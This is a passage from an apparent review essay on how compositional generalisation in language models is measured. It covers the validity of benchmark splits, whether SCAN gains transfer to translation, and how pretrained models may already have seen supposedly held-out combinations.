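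The low concurrence may mean that some compositional tests do not measure what they are meant to, and Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers still have much work to do to find out. The tests could also be valid but disagree because they measure different abilities, such as coping with longer sentences and using a known verb in a new place. But this cannot fully explain the disagreement, because even the length splits of the four data sets agreed at only 0.16 on average.

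Discriminant validity also looks doubtful. Five of the ten pairs with high concurrence match an ordinary split with a compositional one. GeoQuery's ordinary split agrees with Spider's three compositional splits at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.53 for GeoQuery's compositional splits. If the compositional splits measured a distinct ability, they should agree better with one another than with an ordinary split. The pattern does not hold in reverse, since Spider's random split agrees with GeoQuery's compositional splits at only 0.32, again because of BART. This is too little evidence to conclude that the splits measure only general ability, but it gives no reason to think that the compositional splits measure a distinct ability they all share.

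In a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 tests and found similar problems with tests of other abilities. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with each other. In a smaller group of tests covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as testing the same ability. Agreement between GeoQuery and Spider could likewise come more from their format than from composition.

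Desai and colleagues based their approach on a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, in which researchers measure every ability by every method. To apply it to composition, researchers would make ordinary and compositional splits of both artificial and natural data for the same task, and test many more than six approaches. They could then see whether compositional splits agree across the two kinds of data after allowing for each model's general ability. The field is some way from doing this, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which covers vision models, notes that there is no established standard method for assessing compositional generalisation.

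### From SCAN to translation

Another way to test whether SCAN is informative is to improve a model on SCAN and see whether it also gets better at translation. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) did this with small Transformers trained from scratch.

A Transformer uses attention to combine information from words, however far apart they are. Because the dependencies in SCAN are local, Chaabouni and colleagues changed the model to favour nearby words. They also added a gate, a learned number that controls how much attention contributes at each layer. They then trained the same designs to translate from German into English, using the TED talks of IWSLT 2014.

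| Model | SCAN, "jump" | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate, convolutions instead of attention | 25.7% | 33.44 |
| Gate, attention limited to nearby words | 33.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate, learned weighting by distance | 43.0% | 34.66 |

Every change raised accuracy on "jump", but not on SCAN as a whole. Adding convolutions lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 38.4% on a split whose training data never combines "around" with "right". None of the changes meaningfully improved translation. Three of the four models scored below the standard Transformer, and the fourth's lead of 0.02 BLEU is not statistically significant.

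Chaabouni and colleagues then tested on Nepali and Sinhala, which have far less translated text, the one design that had not made translation worse. It beat the standard Transformer in all four directions, with relative gains of 3.6% to 13.1%. The largest gain was from 4.43 to 5.01 BLEU in translation from English into Nepali, where both models were very poor. The version with attention limited to nearby words did worse than the standard Transformer in every direction, even though its "jump" score was ten times as high. Models with higher SCAN scores were therefore not reliably better at translation, even when data were scarce.

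They also built a compositional test from the English–French part of Europarl. Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it, so "new response" is "nouvelle réponse" but "specific response" is "réponse spécifique". The researchers chose eight nouns and kept only training sentences where each noun appeared with a single adjective, or none. "Response", for instance, appeared only with "specific". The 659 test sentences paired these nouns with adjectives that need the opposite order. This test is close to SCAN's "jump" split but uses sentences from real text.

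The standard Transformer sometimes dropped the adjective or replaced it with one that suited the familiar word order. For example, it translated "good solution" as "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution". Chaabouni and colleagues counted how often a translation contained both the expected noun and the expected adjective. The modified model did a relative 14% better on this measure, while BLEU rose by only 1.4%.

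The count is imperfect because it includes good synonyms in the right position as failures. The experiment also does not show that the gain came from the same ability that SCAN tests. Weighting words by distance might help with French adjectives simply because an adjective is usually next to its noun. Still, this is the best evidence that an improvement on SCAN can carry over to new combinations in real text. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that SCAN is useful for developing models as long as researchers check that ordinary performance does not suffer.

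### Larger pretrained models

The models in both studies are small by current standards, and Sun and colleagues did not test models that learn from examples in a prompt. Fu and Liu (2026) report more recent results on the same data sets in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They fine-tuned two language models from 2024, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model when its whole output was correct. The table gives exact-match accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

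| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% → 18.5% | 18.4% → 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% → 71.5% | 78.1% → 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% → 83.9% | 82.1% → 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% → 52.5% | 73.7% → 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% → 45.9% | 28.2% → 32.1% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1% → 83.1% | 78.7% → 80.5% |

After fine-tuning alone, Qwen is 23 points ahead of Llama on GeoQuery's template split and 15 points behind on its length split. The two splits use the same questions, so natural data do not give a consistent ranking even within one data set. Among the artificial sets, Qwen leads on SCAN and Llama on CFQ.

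The tests agree much better about the training method, since reinforcement learning raised both models' scores on every test. Part of the gain may come from training for longer, but an artificial test would have been enough to tell whether the extra stage helps on GeoQuery, though not which of the two models to use there.

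## Can a held-out combination stay unseen by a pretrained model?

A train-test split controls only the data that researchers supply. That was enough for Lake and Baroni, who trained their networks from scratch. But a pretrained model has already been trained on a large part of the web, where phrases like "jump twice" and "liked the hedgehog" are easy to find. It may therefore have already seen the combinations that a test treats as new, a problem that *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls combination leakage.

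### How exposed each kind of test is

Europarl has been public since 2005, so the training data of a model trained on the web may include the test sentences and their translations, as well as the held-out combinations. Such a model might do equally well on the minimum- and maximum-divergence tests, and its generalisation score would then be close to 1 even if it could not translate new combinations.

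Rule-generated tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. The web contains plenty of sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, but few COGS formulas outside copies of COGS itself. Pretraining is therefore more likely to show a model how the English words combine than what the correct output looks like. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) still consider tests like SCAN and COGS a poor fit for pretrained models, because their splits were designed for models trained from scratch and their simple English is probably well represented in pretraining text.

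The sentences in a hand-written suite are new when written, but a pretrained model may already have seen some of their phrases. "Visited the lawyer" can be missing from a Europarl training set and still be common online. Once the suite is published, the next generation of models may be trained on its sentences too.

Researchers can repair a rule-generated test by rerunning the grammar with different words, and they can add new items to a hand-written suite. These methods do not work for a parliamentary speech, because changing its words makes it less natural.

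### Invented words in place of real ones

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete "There are two …". A child who says "wugs" must have applied a rule, because she cannot have heard the word before, whereas she could have answered "slugs" from memory.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) replaced held-out words in COGS, such as "hedgehog", with strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in C4, the web text on which T5 was pretrained. When they fine-tuned T5 on the altered training set, its accuracy on new combinations was between 64% and 69%, compared with 83% on the original COGS. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

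A model represents each unit of its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding, which it learns during pretraining. Kim and colleagues also tried a more radical replacement, using new units for the held-out words, with embeddings that T5 had never used. Accuracy on new combinations then fell to between 6% and 32%.

Sun and colleagues extended the experiment with invented strings to GeoQuery and to the "turn left" split of SCAN. Scores fell sharply for the pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for the models trained from scratch. Using invented strings also changed which models did best. On "turn left", the rankings with and without them had a concurrence of only 0.23 to 0.29.

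### Leaked combinations or unfamiliar words?

We would expect these falls if the original scores depended on leaked combinations. But T5 has to read "bahufowu" as several short pieces that it has never seen together, which could lower its score even if no combination had leaked.

Kim and colleagues included a test that helps separate the two explanations. If an invented word appears as a subject in training, some test sentences use it as a subject again, and others use it as an object. Only the second kind requires a new combination. The table gives T5's accuracy on both kinds, leaving out the tests of new sentence structures.

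| Held-out word | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real word | 97% | 96% |
| Invented string (four types) | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New embedding, random | 79% | 37% |
| New embedding, average of existing ones | 38% | 7% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points in both, so the drop comes mostly from the unfamiliar words themselves. Many occurrences of "hedgehog" in pretraining evidently help T5, but this comparison gives no sign that occurrences as an object help in particular.

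Leakage also cannot fully explain the large gap between familiar and new roles that appears with new embeddings. If the new embeddings only removed an unfair advantage, a pretrained model should still do about as well as one with no pretraining. But a smaller version of T5 got 28% on new combinations with pretraining and 75% without it. So the new embeddings must also create a difficulty, perhaps because pretraining leaves a model poorly prepared for vocabulary units unlike any it has used.

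The comparison with models trained from scratch is inconclusive. Replacing "river" with a random string deprives a pretrained model of everything it had learned about rivers, but doesn't affect a model trained from scratch, because every word is arbitrary to that model before training. Sun and colleagues also replaced words in GeoQuery's ordinary split, which does not deliberately hold out any combinations, so any fall in performance there would have to come mainly from the unfamiliar words.

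Evidence suggests that pretraining also helps in ways that have little to do with leaked English phrases. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made performance worse. Code contains some English in its comments and names, but it is a poor source of sentences like those in COGS.

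### Searching the pretraining text

A cleaner test would use familiar words in combinations that are absent from the model's training data. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) looked for such combinations among adjective-noun pairs. They asked questions of the form "Is a fake watch still a watch?" about 798 pairs, 180 of which never occur in C4. Some of the adjectives, such as "fake", often make the noun no longer apply, while others, such as "useful", usually do not.

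Whether a fake crowd is still a crowd can depend on the situation. It arguably is if it consists of paid actors, but not if it consists of painted dummies. In their first experiment, Ross and colleagues therefore described two situations for each of 28 pairs, with each situation settling the question. The largest versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 answered about as well as people. Every model except Llama 2 70B Chat, which lost points because it often answered "Unsure", did as well on pairs absent from C4 as on frequent pairs. However, only six of the 28 pairs were absent from C4.

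The second experiment used all 798 pairs without a situation, and counted a model's answer as good if it was close to the average human rating. Most models again did well on the unseen pairs. But a crude rule based only on the type of adjective, answering "Unsure" for every "fake" and "Definitely yes" for every "useful", beat every model except Llama 3 70B. A model can therefore score well on an unseen pair without working out how that adjective affects that noun.

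The search also has limits. The makers of these models have not disclosed their training text, so Ross and colleagues used C4 as a stand-in. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) add in *CompoST* that even public training text is so large that researchers can hardly check for anything beyond exact matches. An exact search for "homemade cat" would miss "a cat that my aunt made at home".

Other models do depend on which combinations they have seen. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On synthetic data, its accuracy fell steadily as test combinations went from fully seen to fully unseen in training. The result for adjectives therefore can't be assumed to hold for pretrained models in general.

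### Training on a corpus with constructions removed

Researchers can also control what a model has read by pretraining it themselves. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues remove every sentence containing a chosen construction from a natural corpus and train small language models on the rest. They then test the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, a model should give "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence with "herself".

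Some filters remove a construction only when it occurs with the words used in the test. A model might see passives of other verbs, and a certain verb in the active, but never that verb in the passive. The "hedgehog" test in COGS has the same design, but its training text is synthetic.

Removing the direct evidence generally affected accuracy only modestly. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that memorisation alone cannot explain the models' success. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs of similar size but generalised no better.

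Filtering need not change a corpus much. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removes direct evidence for two constructions, one of them questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the dog that barked asleep?" The filters were designed to err towards removing too much, yet they removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences.

If a model can learn a construction it has never seen, it must have learned it from other sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those sentences. They trained five Transformers on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and estimated how much each sentence contributed to a model's preferences on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained the model again.

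When Dai and colleagues removed the influential sentences, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and every model, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. The influential sentences tended to share part of the phenomenon's structure. They met some or all of the structural conditions in its filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones.

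A corpus can therefore lack a combination and still contain many related examples that help a model handle it. This fits Moisio and colleagues' finding that other kinds of noun phrase help a model with prepositional phrases in subjects. So we cannot judge how hard a combination should be for the model just by proving that it is absent.

Filtered training gives the strongest guarantee of novelty in natural text, but it has only been practical for small models. Dai and colleagues' models had about 67 million parameters. Some phenomena were too hard for these models even when they were trained on the full corpus, including one type of question on which they scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. BLiMP also tests which sentence a model prefers, and a model can prefer the right sentence without being able to interpret or translate it. Dai and colleagues cite other studies in which models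 failed to generalise to some constructions.

### Writing new tests around fixed training data

Moisio and colleagues suggest choosing only the test sentences. To do this for a pretrained model, researchers would have to count the compounds in its pretraining text, which would require access to the text and a parser fast enough to process it. In a corpus of a trillion words, most of the combinations that never occur would probably be odd ones like "homemade cat", so a test made of them would lose some of the naturalness that motivates using real text.

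A more practical version controls the fine-tuning data and builds new test sentences from real expressions. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) did this with annotated social media posts in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. In real posts, certain insults and threats occur mostly with certain groups, so a model may learn to recognise a threat only when it targets a familiar group. Calabrese and colleagues used language models to write new posts in which each expression occurs equally often with every group.

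The table shows how well Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, recognises threats after being fine-tuned for the task. The score is a version of F1, which combines the share of threats the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

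The model trained on real posts lost 17 points on balanced ones. The balanced posts' artificial style may explain some of this loss, but probably not all of it, because the model trained on them did almost as well on real posts. Gemma's pretraining data presumably included threats against all sorts of people, yet after fine-tuning on skewed data the model still failed to apply what it had learned from them. A controlled fine-tuning set can therefore reveal a real weakness even when the combinations are not strictly new to the model.

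For their main benchmark, Calabrese and colleagues went further and reserved some expressions for the test, partly to avoid contamination. This relaxes the usual requirement that every part occurs in training. The approach also required people to validate the roughly 8,000 posts in the final version, because only 76% of the 800 generated posts that an expert checked had the correct label.

### Asking the model to write the rules

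Xu and colleagues propose dropping the split, so that there are no held-out combinations to leak. They show a model every example in a small data set and ask it to write a Python program that produces the outputs.

Each input is a string of four letters, and each letter has two possible values, so there are 16 possible inputs. The output is a grid of 16 cells, each containing a dot or a star. Each letter determines four of the cells. A program that uses this structure needs only eight rules, one for each value of each letter, while a program that does not may list all 16 cases separately.

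Xu and colleagues convert each program into a table of rules and add up the number of letters and cells that the rules mention. Eight rules with one letter and four cells each give a size of 8 × 5 = 40. Sixteen complete cases, with four letters and 16 cells each, give 16 × 20 = 320. Every wrong output adds 20, as if the program needed another complete case to correct it. The score is then:

`C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280`

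Here L is the table size plus the penalty for errors, limited to the range from 40 to 320. A program with eight perfect rules scores 100, and one that lists every case scores 0. A program with a table of size 40 and seven wrong outputs has an L of 180 and scores 50.

The table shows average scores for five of the eleven models, depending on which cells each letter controls.

| Model | A row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
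|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four arrangements are equally compositional, so a model that looked for which letter controls which cell should do equally well on each. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on visual or sequential patterns, since a row is a continuous stretch of text and a column is not. Some models failed by writing short programs with many errors, and others by writing nearly correct programs that listed most of the cases.

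The score is a doubtful measure of compositional generalisation. A program that lists all 16 cases is correct, and a model may write one because it is the safest solution. Difficulty with programming is probably not the reason, since four models wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when Xu and colleagues told them the rules. But discovering a rule from examples and applying it to new cases are different skills. When Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the examples and asked for the outputs of unseen inputs, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 100% right with rows and 53% with columns. For writing the rules, it scored 64.5 with rows and 0 with columns.

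That comparison also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to test the model on new, arbitrary rules. The researchers had generated their rules at random, so the model could not have seen the held-out outputs during pretraining either. Such rules protect an ordinary split just as well. They don't help with natural language, because a pretrained model already knows its rules, and Xu and colleagues say they have no clear way to score rules written in ordinary words.

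### What recent scores can still show

Leakage can raise a score, but there is no obvious way it could lower one, so failures are easier to interpret than successes. The two models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned scored about 80% on COGS and CFQ, far more than the networks of 2019 and 2020. These gains may come from better composition, from familiarity with English and SPARQL, or from having seen the data sets. But after fine-tuning alone, neither model reached 20% on SCAN's length split, so whatever was in their pretraining data was not enough to make them produce longer action sequences reliably. Recent scores on split translation corpora are scarce, so it is hard to say how current models would do on a test like Europarl's.

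In Fu and Liu's experiments, fine-tuned models that got a new combination wrong often reproduced a structure that was common in the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning improved the models' first answers but made little difference when each model had many attempts at a question. So the fine-tuned models could often produce the right answer but were more likely to give a more familiar one. A split can reveal this tendency even if the pretraining text contained the combination.

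CompoST is designed to work even though nobody can establish what a model has read. Schmidt and colleagues test whether a model that has the parts of a question can also handle the whole question. One question asks for the spouse of the person who is Marian Shields Robinson's child and Malia Obama's parent, and simpler questions cover each of these relations. The model must write a query for DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. The score is again F1, calculated here from the query's results on a scale from 0 to 1.

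Schmidt and colleagues made three versions, with training sets that include parts up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the size of the full question. The best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 respectively. Unfamiliar database terms might explain some of these failures, so they also put questions and queries covering every necessary part into the prompt. Even then, no model scored above 0.57. Leakage would only have made the task easier, so this is good evidence that these models could not reliably assemble long queries from parts they had been given. The evidence is weaker for shorter questions, which the models handled much better.

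A low score can also mean that a model did not answer in the expected way. Dhar and colleagues tested twelve models on adjectives and nouns, with questions such as whether a small elephant is a small animal. On one task, a version of Llama 2 scored 78 before instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and 18 after. The tuning is unlikely to have destroyed the model's understanding of adjectives. Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the models' internal states, and the classifiers did better than chance in all the model families. The internal states therefore contained information about the answers, although this does not show that the models used it.

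Reports conflict even about the best-known case in COGS, the prepositional phrase in the subject. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS task with a hard one on which they say no current model makes any progress. But Moisio and colleagues review work in which pretrained models had no difficulty with prepositional phrases in subjects. The two claims most likely concern different models or training methods, which is another reason to report a model's training data along with its score.

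The language models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their failures don't establish the limits of current models. A newer model might do well on CompoST, but the generator that produced the benchmark's questions is now public. Researchers would first have to generate new questions to make sure that the answers were not in the model's training data.
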